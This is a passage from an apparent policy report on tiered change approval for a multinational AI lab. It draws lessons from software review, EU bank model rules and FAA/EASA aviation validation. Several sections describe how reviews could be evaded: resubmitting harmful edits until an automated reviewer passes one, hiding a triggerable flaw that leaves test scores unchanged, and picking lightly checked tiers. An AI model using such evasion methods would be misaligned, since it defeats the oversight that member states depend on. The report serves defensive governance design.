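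Automated reviewers would probably help a joint lab most by checking changes before a human signatory sees them. If a tool detects within minutes that the proportions in a data mixture add up to 103%, the engineer can fix them straight away. Otherwise the signatory might find the error the next day and send the request back, which could add another day.

Automated approval is less convincing as a replacement for the second signature. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. The two products might then miss the same flaws. Control of the reviewer also matters in a joint lab, because if France runs the tool that approves French changes, the tool's approval doesn't protect Poland against France.

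Each state could instead run its own automated reviewer on every change, which would give all of them a quick check at any hour. However, a dishonest engineer could then submit variations of a harmful edit until one passed. A human signatory would become suspicious after the third attempt, but a tool that answers in a minute and keeps no record of earlier attempts could let someone try hundreds in a day. The lab would at least need to log rejected versions and have people from other states look through them.

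### Accidents and sabotage

Where these studies measure quality at all, they measure accidental defects. The reverts and follow-up fixes that He and colleagues counted, like DORA's failure rate, depend on somebody noticing a problem. A saboteur would try to write a change that passes its tests, works as expected and gives nobody a reason to reverse it.

Sabotage is also probably so rare in ordinary companies that these measures couldn't show whether review prevents it. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year, of which 500 cause problems by accident and one is deliberate sabotage. If a new approval rule stops the sabotage but none of the accidents, the number of harmful changes falls from 501 to 500. The rule would appear to have no effect in a study of failure rates, even if the one change it stopped would have done more damage than all the others combined. The rule might also deter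 people from attempting sabotage, and the data wouldn't show that either.

Software teams' records are therefore much more useful for estimating how much a foreign signature would slow a lab down than for judging how well it would protect the model. The revert rate at He and colleagues' company, for example, would have stayed steady even if several of the changes that skipped human review had been successful sabotage.

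## Tiered change approval in banking

Banks sort changes into tiers under two schemes. The first covers changes to their computer systems, which colleagues usually approve. The second covers changes to the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, and a government supervisor must approve the most important of these. The second scheme is closer to cross-national sign-off, because the supervisor is outside the bank and has reason to suspect that the bank wants to tilt the model in its own favour.

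### Changes to computer systems

Financial firms commonly recognise four types of technical change. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as replacing a worn-out disk, and follows a procedure the firm has authorised in advance. A normal change goes through the firm's full change process. A major change is one the firm considers high-risk or high-impact, such as moving customer accounts to a new database. Major changes usually need approval from management and from a change advisory board, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules changes. An emergency change is urgent, often because something has already broken, and goes through a faster version of the process.

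Standard changes are a fourth option besides prior approval, prior notification and later notification. They need no individual approval because someone has already approved the procedure. One careful review can cover thousands of changes, as long as engineers follow the procedure.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, reviewed how such changes turned out in 2019, using figures from 23 banks, insurers and other firms. An incident here means an interruption to a service, a drop in its quality, or a fault that hasn't affected the service yet.

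| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Over 1 million (about 35,000 per firm) | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

These figures come from the firms' own records but are approximate. For example, the FCA puts the number of incidents caused by changes at 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. Only 14% of the incidents affected customers.

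The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none all year. The FCA questions how much assurance such boards provide, and suggests that many of them mainly schedule changes rather than decide whether to allow them.

### Whether the boards did any good

The changes that the boards examined failed more than twice as often as the average change. Firms send their boards the most difficult changes, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the boards were useless.

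In 2019, 3.8% of major changes failed with board review in place. If 6% would have caused incidents without review, the boards prevented about 1,500 incidents that year. If 3.8% would have failed anyway, the boards prevented none. The FCA's figures are equally consistent with both possibilities. Distinguishing them would require data on how often similar changes fail when they skip the board.

The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because a board that improves changes could have the same record as one that approves everything unread. Engineers might drop or repair weak proposals because they know a board will see them. A board might ask for a better plan for undoing a change and approve it a week later, or move two conflicting changes to different weekends. None of this would necessarily be recorded as a rejection. A joint lab could test whether its signatories review what they approve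 by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed change and seeing whether anyone objects.

The boards may have had too much to review. The 23 firms averaged nearly 3,000 major changes each, or about 57 a week. A single board that met for two hours a week would have had about two minutes for each. Large firms presumably have several boards, and some major changes may never reach one, but it seems unlikely that most of these changes were reviewed closely. Major changes were only about 7% of the total, so even a tier with a small share of the changes can have more than its reviewers can handle.

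Major changes also caused only about a fifth of the incidents, going by the lower of the FCA's two totals, so even perfect boards would not have prevented the other four-fifths. Firms can accept this if the remaining accidents are mostly minor. The same gap would be more worrying in a joint lab, because a saboteur can choose which tier to attack and would probably pick one that nobody examines closely.

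### Emergencies and suppliers

Emergency changes caused slightly fewer incidents than average, despite the faster checks. The FCA suggests that staff may have been especially careful, or that an incident was already open for the problem they were fixing, so nobody recorded a new one. If the second explanation is right, the 1.5% figure is too low.

The emergency route accounted for 3% to 5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links heavy use to old technology, which is plausible, but staff can also label a change an emergency to avoid a slow queue. A joint lab would need an emergency route for cases like the overnight rollbacks described earlier. It would also need to track how often each team used the route and have another state's staff review each use soon afterwards.

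Most of the firms also failed to track changes made by their suppliers, although outside teams did over 30% of the development work. Suppliers often didn't tell their customers what they had changed. A joint lab could have the same problem with, say, an update to the software that runs its chips, which even its strictest tier of approval would miss if nobody reported it.

The FCA also compared firms and found that those releasing smaller changes more often had fewer failures, which agrees with DORA's findings on bundling. Firms whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year also had fewer failures, so a new lab's first year may be its worst. But firms that did more of their work using DevOps, which merges development with operations and which DORA's research tends to favour, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because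 the sample was so small, and the same caution should apply to the other two comparisons.

### Changes to credit-risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital, so supervisors multiply each loan by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted exposure. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50. At the basic international minimum of 8%, the bank needs €4 of capital for that loan, though banks usually need more in practice.

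With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. If it changes a model so that borrowers look safer, it can hold less capital and earn a higher return on the capital it still holds. The change might make the model more accurate, or it might be an error that happens to favor the bank, and often the bank won't be sure which.

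The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these changes into three tiers using two kinds of trigger: a list of types of change, and the size of the fall in risk-weighted exposure.

| Kind of approval | Fall that triggers it | Examples from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 1.5% of the whole banking group's risk-weighted exposure to credit losses, or 15% of the part the model covers | A new definition of default; a new modelling approach |
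| Prior notification, at least two months ahead | 5% of the part the model covers | A new data source; new rules for overriding the model's ratings |
| Later notification, at least once a year | None | Everything else |

Either trigger is enough, so a change on the first list needs approval even if it barely affects the numbers. The thresholds apply only to decreases, presumably because a change that makes loans look riskier raises the capital the bank must hold, and few banks would cheat to raise it.

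During the two months' notice, the supervisor can challenge the bank's choice of tier or argue that the change breaks the rules. If the supervisor decides that the change belongs in the top tier, the bank has to apply for approval. Because the bank sorts its own changes, the supervisor needs this chance to check the choice of tier before the change takes effect, which later notification can't provide.

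The scheme also leaves out ordinary use of an unchanged model. A bank can issue another thousand mortgages of a kind its model already rates without telling anyone. A joint lab could similarly require sign-off to edit an approved training program but not to run it.

Two months' notice would be far too long for an AI lab, since Olmo 3's large model took only 56 days. Credit-risk models change much more slowly. Some banks worried that the rules would discourage machine learning, which can involve frequent updates. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the rules, replied that credit risk shouldn't normally change often, so the models shouldn't either. A lab could copy the tiers, but its notice periods would have to be hours or days.

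### A worked example

Suppose a banking group has €300 billion of risk-weighted exposure to credit losses. One of its models covers €20 billion of this, for loans to small firms, and another covers €120 billion, for mortgages. The table shows what the thresholds require for four possible changes, assuming none is on a list.

| Model | Fall | Share of what the model covers | Share of the group's total | Result |
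|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | €0.8 billion | 4% | 0.27% | Later notification |
| Small firms | €1.6 billion | 8% | 0.53% | Two months' notice |
| Small firms | €3.2 billion | 16% | 1.07% | Prior approval |
| Mortgages | €4.8 billion | 4% | 1.6% | Prior approval |

The first and last changes are equally large relative to their models, but the last one needs approval because it affects much more lending. If the rules had only the 1.5% test, the bank could have rewritten its small-firm model without prior approval. It could have freed €384 million of capital through the mortgage model (8% of €4.8 billion) and reported the change afterwards if the rules had only the 15% test.

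The bank has to compare the old and new models on the same loans at the same date. Otherwise it could hide the effect of a change behind a shift in its lending.

It also can't split a change to get it into a lower tier. Otherwise, it could make the €3.2 billion change in four steps of €0.8 billion, each less than 5% of what the model then covered, and none would need even advance notice. The 2014 regulation forbids splitting a material change (one that needs prior approval). EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), a proposed revision, spells out what counts as one change. For example, if a bank adopts a new way of counting the money it recovers from collateral and applies it first to one type of collateral and later to others, that is one change. The exception is a change that takes more than a year, which a bank can split if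 it notifies the supervisor of its plan.

The draft is less strict on a single change that affects several models. The bank would apply the 1.5% test to each model separately, mainly to reduce work and complexity. A change that cut the group's total by 1% through each of four models would therefore reduce it by 4% without reaching the 1.5% threshold. Another trigger might still catch it, but this seems like a strange gap in a scheme with so much emphasis on preventing splitting.

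### How the top tier filled up

By 2026, too many changes needed approval. EBA (2026) said in March that the volume of applications had strained supervisors and led to long approval times. Banks were slow to fix known faults in their models because they had to wait for permission. Respondents to the EBA's consultation said that approval had sometimes taken several years for banks under the supervision system led by the European Central Bank (ECB).

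The applications also took up time supervisors needed for their own concerns. In 2025 the ECB made 74 on-site investigations of banks' models, and more than 90% of them were triggered by banks' requests (ECB, 2026). That leaves at most seven that the ECB began for other reasons. The requests included first-time approvals as well as changes to existing models, so they didn't all result from putting too many changes in the top tier. But a supervisor that uses almost all its inspections on what banks submit has few left for suspicious-looking models that no bank has asked to change.

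Several features of the rules probably contributed. The lists applied however small a change's effect was, so any change to the definition of default needed approval. Banks that were unsure about a change had to put it in the highest tier it might belong to. This is sensible for a single change, but across thousands it moves a lot of routine work into higher tiers. The EBA gives the example of adding more years of past data to a model. The 2014 lists put this under prior notification unless it was already material for another reason, and that exception likely led banks to treat it as material.

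Supervisors created some of their own workload by asking banks to repair their models, because the repairs needed approval like any other change. Banks asked the EBA to exempt changes that a supervisor had requested, and it refused. The refusal was reasonable, since a bank can do a requested repair badly. But it means that when supervisors criticise many models at once, they later have to review a burst of applications. The repair programme is now almost over, so part of the overload might have gone away without any reform.

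The rules could discourage banks from testing their models more strictly. Under the 2014 lists, a bank needed approval to change how it tested its models if the change altered its judgement of them, even if the new tests were tougher. Respondents warned that even having to give advance notice of tougher tests gives banks a reason to delay them.

### What the EBA moved down

The EBA's draft still requires prior approval for fundamental changes, whatever their size. These include switching from a simple regression to a neural network, which is harder to interpret and challenge, and switching from a bank's own default records to an outside agency's ratings. A change to the definition of default needs approval only if it alters how the bank applies the definition to retail loans or significantly changes which loans count as in default.

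Most of the rest moves to two months' notice, including small changes to the factors and the years of data that a model uses. A bank must now give notice to remove one of its own tests or lower the pass mark, but it can wait for a later report to disclose an added test or a higher pass mark. This seems like a good idea for almost any approval scheme, because it delays changes that weaken a safeguard and lets people strengthen one immediately.

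The thresholds of 1.5%, 15% and 5% for changes to a model are unchanged. Banks set some other boundaries themselves, such as how many loans have to be reclassified before a change to the definition of default is significant. Respondents wanted a common figure so that all banks would face the same standard. The EBA declined because models and loan portfolios differ too much. That may well be true, but banks have an interest in avoiding scrutiny, and this approach lets them help decide when it applies.

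The EBA also considered three other ways of redrawing the top tier:

- It could have relied entirely on the thresholds, which banks had broadly favoured as the main trigger. This would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years, which the EBA considered too many.
- It could have shortened the lists further and lowered the thresholds to compensate. But lower thresholds would have caught many changes that had never needed approval, and most would have been false alarms.
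- It could have required a change to meet both kinds of trigger. A bank could then have cut its risk-weighted exposure heavily without approval, as long as it found a way of doing so that wasn't on a list.

The 70% figure implies that most changes in the top tier were there because of their type, and only about three in ten because of their measured effect. The EBA keeps a list because some fundamental changes show their effect only at a different stage of the business cycle. For example, a new model might produce the same total as the old one in a good year but rank the wrong borrowers as safe. The numbers would look fine until a recession, when the bank would find it had too little capital. AI training has a similar problem, since a planted flaw could leave every test score unchanged until someone triggers it.

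If supervisors are busy 95% of the time, the earlier queueing arithmetic implies that removing a third of applications would cut the average turnaround from about 20 times the length of a review to less than three times. The real improvement will probably be smaller, because the ECB plans to use the time it saves for inspections it chooses itself.

The draft isn't law until the Commission endorses it. The EBA sent it to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In July the EU's online law database still listed the 2015 version of the regulation as current, so the wider top tier seems to have stayed in force at least until then.

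### Changing the model before the inspection

The ECB shortened the wait without moving any changes out of the top tier. Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to start using a materially changed model shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control staff must first credibly confirm that the model follows the rules, and the bank must be ready to put it into use. The change still needs the ECB's permission, but the ECB now grants it quickly and carries out any thorough inspection later.

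Until the ECB has inspected the new model on site, the bank must use risk weights of at least 98% of the current ones. In the small-firm example, the new model reduces €20 billion of risk-weighted exposure to €16.8 billion, but the 98% floor keeps it at €19.6 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, the bank initially saves €32 million of capital instead of €256 million. When a bank extends an approved model to more loans, the floor is 100%, so it saves no capital until the inspection.

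This works because a bank has two reasons to want a new model. It may want to judge its borrowers more accurately or fix a known fault, and it can now do that without running the old and new models side by side while it waits. It may also want to hold less capital, but the floor postpones most of that reduction. If the new model turns out to be too optimistic, the bank will have been only slightly short of capital in the meantime. The section on assigning changes to tiers covers whether anything in AI training could serve the same purpose as the floor.

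Banks may still have to queue for inspections, but now to have the floor lifted. A bank whose new model would save it €256 million will press for an early inspection, and the ECB can still do only a limited number. But waiting for a financial benefit does less harm than waiting to repair a faulty model. Banks with little to gain from having the floor lifted may not ask for an inspection, which should free inspectors for other work.

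For sensitive cases, the ECB can still use the old route, in which the bank waits for the inspection before making the change. The ECB therefore has to decide which applications are sensitive before it has examined them thoroughly. The main test of the reform will be how often later inspections find serious faults in models that banks are already using, and it is too early to know that.

The new route also depends heavily on the bank's own control staff, who work for the organisation that benefits from a favourable model. The ECB justifies this by saying that its review of banks' models between 2016 and 2021 and the EBA's repair programme have improved both the models and the staff who check them. It therefore relaxed the rule after about ten years of close inspection. A new joint lab would have no such record, so its member states would probably have to require more prior approval at first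 than they eventually needed, then reduce it as they learned how reliable one another's checks were.

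## Tiered change approval in aviation

Aviation is a closer comparison than banking, because the second approval comes from another government. American airlines can't fly an airliner designed in France until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. European airlines likewise need European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approval to fly an American design. Manufacturers keep changing their designs for decades, so each authority keeps receiving changes that the other has already checked. The two have agreed which of these changes to accept without checking them again.

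### Minor and major changes

The FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness (whether the aircraft is safe to fly). Every other change is major. A new bracket for a coffee machine would presumably be minor, and a longer wing would be major. EASA also treats a change as major if it might alter the aircraft's noise or emissions, while the FAA assesses those effects separately.

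Unlike the banking rules, this definition has no numerical threshold, so someone has to judge whether an effect is appreciable. That person often works outside government. The FAA authorises private engineers and companies, known as designees, to do some of its work, and EASA relies on approved design organisations. In answers to industry questions in 2019, EASA confirmed that it automatically accepts minor changes that a designee has approved for a US design holder. A private engineer in the US can therefore approve a minor change for aircraft in Europe without anyone at EASA reviewing it.

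DO-178C, the industry standard for aviation software, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure wouldn't affect safety. At the higher levels, the developer must meet more requirements, and someone other than the author must check more of the work. The level depends on the worst thing a failure could do, so a one-line edit to critical software doesn't get lighter checks for being short. A joint lab could treat a one-line edit to a grader the same way.

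Some major changes also count as "significant", which affects whether the changed aircraft must meet current safety standards or can keep meeting some older ones. The distinction is hard to apply without examples, and the examples go out of date. FAA CPR ARC (2026), a July report by a committee that advises the FAA on this rule, recommended updating them. An AI lab's examples of significant changes would probably need updating every few months.

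### Changes that need no second review

For a change designed in the United States, the FAA is the home authority and EASA is the importing authority. For a French design, the roles are reversed. A change can take one of three routes across the Atlantic:

| Route | What it covers | What the importing authority does | Time limit for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, and "basic" major changes that need no new or revised certificate | Nothing beforehand | None needed |
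| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues the certificate | 15 working days, or 20 for a whole design |
| Technical validation | "Non-basic" changes and most new designs | Examines selected parts of the design | None |

Acceptance needs no application, and it also covers most approved repairs and many standard parts. In June 2025, the FAA and EASA restated the rule for basic major changes in an amendment to the October 2023 edition of the procedures, which seems to be the latest.

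Under acceptance, the home authority checks changes against the importing authority's rules, which still apply. Before the FAA approves a basic major change to an American aircraft, for example, it has to check the change against European requirements as well as its own. In a joint lab, a French team could similarly check its own routine edits against rules that Poland had helped to write.

Acceptance is a loose form of later notification. Each year the home authority gives the importing authority a list of the approvals it has issued, and the importing authority picks some to examine. A lab would need to do this weekly or even daily, because a year could cover several generations of models.

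The FAA and EASA agreed not to use the audits to question an approval already given unless they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules. Otherwise, the agencies use the results to improve the procedures and train staff. A joint lab would need to be able to reverse a change on weaker grounds, such as an edit that nobody can explain, because it might never find proof that the change was harmful.

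### A certificate within 15 working days

Suppose an American company designs a cargo hook for a helicopter that the FAA and EASA have both certified. The hook uses materials and tests that both authorities know well. It needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification to an existing design. The FAA approves the hook and sends EASA a description, any changes to the operating limits, and a statement that the hook meets European requirements. EASA checks that nothing is missing and issues its own certificate without a technical review.

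EASA has 15 working days to complete a streamlined validation. When someone asked in 2019 whether it could be quicker, EASA replied that 15 days was the maximum. Another questioner called the figure "far beyond reality", and EASA answered that the period starts only when it has the complete package. EASA's current guidance for applicants, *Application process*, gives the same limit.

The company will probably wait longer, because its application goes to the FAA first. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate (TC) / Supplemental Type Certificate* (2019) allows the FAA 30 working days to check and classify the application and prepare the package. If both authorities use all their time, the company waits 45 working days, or nine weeks, even if no documents are missing. A joint lab could copy approval without technical review but would have to automate the paperwork.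 Software could check within seconds that a request is complete and has the home state's signature.

The importing authority also has to accept the home authority's decision that a change is basic. If it doubts the decision, it can mark the change for an audit, but it has to issue the certificate first. European bank supervisors, by contrast, can challenge a bank's choice of tier during the two months' notice. The aviation rule prevents arguments about classification from delaying approvals, but a wrongly classified change may already be flying when the importing authority first looks at it.

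### What makes a change non-basic

A major change needs technical validation if it meets any of these ten criteria:

- It affects something on the importing authority's list of "safety emphasis items", which are its particular safety concerns for that class of product.
- It needs a new or amended exemption from a rule, an extra rule for an unusual design, or a finding that an alternative to a rule is equally safe.
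- The home authority has classified it as significant.
- It affects certain mandatory safety orders that the importing authority has issued.
- The applicant wants to show that it meets the rules by a method the two authorities haven't already agreed.
- It uses technology that is new to the importing authority.
- It uses familiar technology in a way that calls the usual assumptions about it into question.
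- It affects noise or emissions in certain ways, for example by making new noise tests necessary.
- It appreciably affects the information that EASA approves for safe operation, such as the minimum training for pilots.
- The home authority designates it as non-basic for any other reason.

Most of these criteria depend less on the size of a change than on whether the authorities have dealt with something similar before. A large modification can be basic if both sides know how to judge it, while a small device that works in a new way needs review. If a joint lab followed this approach, another state would have to review the first example of a new kind of grader, but might not have to review the tenth. This is a good way to catch honest mistakes, which are most likely when people do something unfamiliar, but it is less useful against a saboteur, who could wait until graders of that kind no longer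 needed review.

Technology counts as new only if it is new to the importing authority as a whole, and managers are responsible for telling their staff about earlier cases. Otherwise an authority could demand a fresh review whenever an experienced engineer retired. For the same reason, a joint lab would need a searchable record of past decisions, especially if its member states sent engineers for only a year or two at a time.

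The lists of safety emphasis items are also worth copying. Each authority writes and publishes its own, so applicants know in advance what it will want to examine. The two authorities have agreed to revise their lists frequently, with the aim of shortening them. When one is confident that its partner understands a concern, it can move that item to a second list, which the partner checks alone. A member state of a joint lab could publish a similar list, so its partners would know what they had to do to shorten it.

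### Technical validation

The importing authority acknowledges an application for technical validation within 10 working days and asks for any missing information within 30. It then learns about the design, mainly through meetings, and writes a work plan of what it will examine. For most new aircraft designs, it also makes familiarisation flights. After the importing authority finishes the planned work, the home authority certifies that the design meets the importing side's requirements, and the importing authority issues its approval.

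The importing authority's work plan has to stay within the criteria that made the project non-basic, and the home authority is supposed to challenge anything outside them. An engineer who wants to review a test report has to justify this in the plan and get a manager's approval. The importing authority relies on the home authority's findings for everything else, so even the strictest route is a partial review. A similar plan could help a joint lab with its largest requests, because a signatory who had agreed at the start what to examine would be less likely to keep raising new questions.

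When the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one whose rule it is has the final say. Other disputes go up through successive levels of management and, if necessary, to a joint board. The procedures set no deadline for resolving them, so a company could wait months while the authorities argue.

An applicant can ask the importing authority to validate a design after the home authority has finished or nearly finished its own work, or have both authorities work at the same time. An importing authority that starts late may ask for new tests or changes to a finished design. When the two work at the same time, it can state its requirements while the design is still easy to alter, and the two approvals can arrive almost together. The authorities can also divide up the checks and agree on a single set of requirements that satisfies both. However, the importing authority may spend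 time on a design that the manufacturer later abandons or changes. For a joint lab, simultaneous review would make most sense for the few large decisions that researchers prepare over several weeks.

### How long validation takes

There seem to be no published figures on how long these validations take. The FAA and EASA have agreed to record the time from application to approval, and the hours they spend on non-basic projects. But *Aviation Certification* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found the FAA's data too unreliable to compare validations in different countries. The FAA also hadn't evaluated whether the process as a whole was working.

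GAO examined the FAA's procedures with the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil and found that none set a time limit for completing a technical validation. EASA had already said in 2019 that it did not commit to finishing one in 90 days. The closest thing to a target is in the Brazilian and US authorities' *ANAC & FAA Validation Work Plan Job Aid*, under which a first work plan is expected within three months of an acceptable application. An applicant could therefore wait three months to learn what the other authority wants to review.

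GAO interviewed 14 manufacturers, trade groups and other industry representatives. They consistently reported that validation times had become unpredictable, and six blamed the lack of deadlines. One said this made it hard to meet delivery dates. Officials from two foreign authorities said they often had more applications than they could review at once, and those from one authority added that they also had to serve their own country's manufacturers. A signatory in a joint lab could face the same conflict if its government also expected it to work on national projects.

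Aviation authorities have a small workload by an AI lab's standards. US companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for validation to foreign authorities from 2019 to 2021, or about 1,300 a year. The earlier example of a lab's approval backlog assumed that many changes every working day. The total excludes accepted changes, which need no application and may be far more numerous. Aviation authorities struggle to keep up even though their procedures exempt every minor change, so a joint lab would have to exempt a much larger share of its changes.

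### After the 737 MAX

A second government's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch a fatal flaw. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, and EASA and other authorities validated that certification. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software that relied on false readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. GAO notes that the accidents raised questions about the oversight of all these authorities.

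A tiered scheme can fail in this way even if everyone follows the rules. An authority that concentrates on what its partner has marked as new or unusual depends on the partner to notice those features. If a manufacturer describes a new function as a small extension of a familiar system and the home authority agrees, the importing authority may never examine it. Mistaken assumptions are even easier to miss, because they may not appear in the application as changes. After the accidents, foreign authorities asked more questions about how pilots interact with the controls and how designers expect pilots to react in abnormal situations.

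Twelve of the 14 people or organisations GAO interviewed said the accidents had reduced foreign authorities' trust in the FAA's certifications. A few had received questions in areas where those authorities used to accept the FAA's findings. EASA declined to take part in the study, and the interviewees may have exaggerated because they want faster approvals. But FAA officials had also seen more requests for data and testing from some authorities. Most interviewees also blamed growing differences between countries' safety rules, so lost trust probably accounts for only part of the delay.

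The written tiers barely changed between the FAA's guide from February 2019, shortly before the second crash, and the October 2023 procedures. Both require the importing authority to accept the home authority's classification, and both give 15 and 20 working days for streamlined validation. The extra scrutiny seems to have come mostly through technical validation, where the importing authority already had some discretion over how closely to look. The procedures name a past accident involving a similar design as a reason to review test reports.

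This discretion lets an authority respond to a failure without renegotiating the agreement, but it makes the delays hard to predict. The loss of trust affected other companies' products as well as Boeing's. In a joint lab, one harmful edit by a French team could similarly lead the other states to examine every French change more closely.

Closer examination can cause very long delays if reviewers are already busy. Suppose a review takes an hour and reviewers are busy 75% of the time. By the simple queueing formula, a request takes four hours on average, including waiting time. If distrust makes each review take 30% longer, reviewers are busy 97.5% of the time and the average request takes 52 hours. A lab that expects some incidents therefore needs to have spare reviewers before the incidents happen.

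Boeing had hoped to have the smaller MAX 7 certified in 2022, but in June 2026 the FAA was still in the final stages of certifying both it and the larger MAX 10, Shepardson reports in *La FAA propose d'accélérer les procédures de certification des nouveaux avions commerciaux*. Boeing had run into a series of problems, so we can't tell how much of the delay the lost trust caused. EASA's director called its own validation of the MAX 10 a top priority.

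### Similar rules and years of trust

The FAA and EASA can check designs for each other only because their rules are similar. Each publishes a list of the significant differences between its standards and the other's, so the home authority knows which extra requirements to apply. The two agencies are still trying to reduce these differences. *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed aligning some of its airliner rules with EASA's to make certification quicker and cheaper. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies announced the same month that their leaders would regularly review progress on approvals for newer kinds of aircraft. A joint lab has an advantage because its member states can write one set of rules before they start.

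EASA and the FAA have taken longer to build trust in each other. Their *EASA/FAA Validation Improvement Roadmap* (2018) describes an effort, begun in 2015, to reduce validation work by 2022. Nine years after the effort began, they were still negotiating how far to trust each other on gliders and hot-air balloons.

*Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, sets out what the two agencies agreed for balloons, gliders, light aeroplanes and small helicopters of conventional design. The importing authority normally reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data, and has two months to comment. It also deals with any new special conditions or methods of showing compliance, and leaves the rest to the home authority. Aircraft with electric or hybrid propulsion don't qualify, whatever their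 size.

The authorities plan to stop routinely reviewing the manuals after two years if they have resolved the problems they find. Meanwhile, they will record each other's comments, train staff in each other's requirements and hold a yearly workshop. They eventually want to accept these aircraft automatically, but the February 2026 version of the agreement still calls the process an intermediate step. A joint lab's signatories could likewise record every objection to a certain kind of edit, and the lab could move such edits to a lower tier once the signatories stopped finding serious problems.

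Audits have done less to build this trust than one would expect from the written procedures. The FAA and its partners were still in the early stages of sample audits and similar checks when GAO reported in January 2024, although the FAA and EASA had been accepting some of each other's approvals without technical validation since 2017. They could do this partly because they already knew each other's work well. Member states of a new lab won't have that familiarity, so they would need working audits before accepting changes without review.

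European countries also avoid most cross-national approvals among themselves, because EASA approves aircraft designs for all 27 EU members. A European lab could similarly create one review office with staff from every member state. All requests would join a shared queue, which would be much faster than collecting signatures from particular countries. But each state would have to trust the whole office, including how it assigns reviews, and a state that feared tampering might still want its own engineer to examine the most sensitive changes.

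Aviation authorities mainly guard against mistakes and against manufacturers who cut corners. They don't usually suspect each other of sabotage, and both would be blamed for a crash. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in a jointly trained model could classify the change as basic, certify that it met every partner's requirements, and rely on the others to accept it. The low-risk aircraft agreement would not protect a partner against this, because it relaxes reviews according to how familiar the design is and how reliable the home authority has been. A patient saboteur would be as reliable as an honest authority until it made the harmful change.

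## How to assign a change to a tier

Banks and aviation authorities both let most changes go ahead without first asking anyone outside, but they choose the exceptions differently. The table compares the European Commission's regulation on credit-risk models with the *Technical Implementation Procedures* shared by EASA and the FAA.

| | Bank capital models | Aircraft designs |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the top tier | A listed type of change, or a large enough fall in risk-weighted exposure | Any of ten criteria, most of them about novelty |
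| Who classifies the change | The bank | The applicant proposes a class and the home authority checks it |
| Time limit | Two months to object to a notified change; none in the regulation for approvals | 15 working days for a basic change that needs a certificate; none for technical validation |
| If the reviewer doesn't answer | A notified change goes ahead; one that needs approval waits | An accepted change goes ahead; one that needs a certificate waits |
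| After a mistake | The supervisor can take measures against a notified change at any time | A later audit can reopen an approval if the design is unsafe or breaks environmental rules |

The schemes treat silence in much the same way, but only the bank supervisor can dispute a classification before the change takes effect. A joint lab would do better to copy the bank scheme here, because the other states have reason to doubt the one proposing a change.

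### Four questions about a training change

Neither set of triggers would suit an AI lab. A bank can calculate what a new model does to its capital requirement, but no single figure captures what a change in training does to a model's behaviour. Aviation's criteria mostly pick out unfamiliar designs, and a saboteur can use a familiar kind of edit. A lab could instead ask what would happen if a harmful change got through:

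- Can the lab undo the change?
- Would anyone discover tampering later?
- How much of the final model does the change affect?
- How often do people make this kind of change?

How easily a lab can undo a change depends on how soon someone notices the harm. Suppose an engineer alters a setting on day 10 of a 56-day run, and a colleague notices on day 40 that it was harmful. The lab can return to the checkpoint from day 10, but it has to repeat 30 days of training. If the colleague had noticed on day 11, the lab would have had to repeat only one day.

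The second question matters because nobody undoes a change they believe is fine. A wrong file name may stop the run within minutes, but a flaw that appears only when a user types a particular phrase could stay hidden for years. The lab can improve its chances of catching such a flaw by keeping old versions, and records complete enough for another state's engineers to repeat a step and compare the results.

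On the third question, a setting in a small experiment affects the final model only through what researchers learn from it, while the same setting in the main run affects every weight. A large edit is a better sign of danger than a small edit is of safety, because a very small edit can sometimes do a lot of damage.

The answers to these three questions could determine the kind of approval:

| Can the lab undo it? | Would it probably discover tampering? | Effect on the final model | Kind of approval |
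|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Any | Prior approval |
| Yes | No | Large | Prior approval |
| Yes | No | Small | Prior notification |
| Yes | Yes | Large | Prior notification |
| Yes | Yes | Small | Later notification |

Nobody seems to have tested a scheme like this, and a lab could reasonably move some of the middle rows up or down.

How often people make a change determines whether the signatories can examine every instance, though it doesn't affect how dangerous each one is. Suppose a kind of change should require prior approval, but people make it 200 times a day. If the lab requires approval each time, signatories will approve most requests without thinking about them, and if it moves the change to a lower tier, nobody will check it in advance. It would be better for signatories to approve a procedure once, as banks do for standard changes, or to sign the combined result of many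 edits before it reaches the main run.

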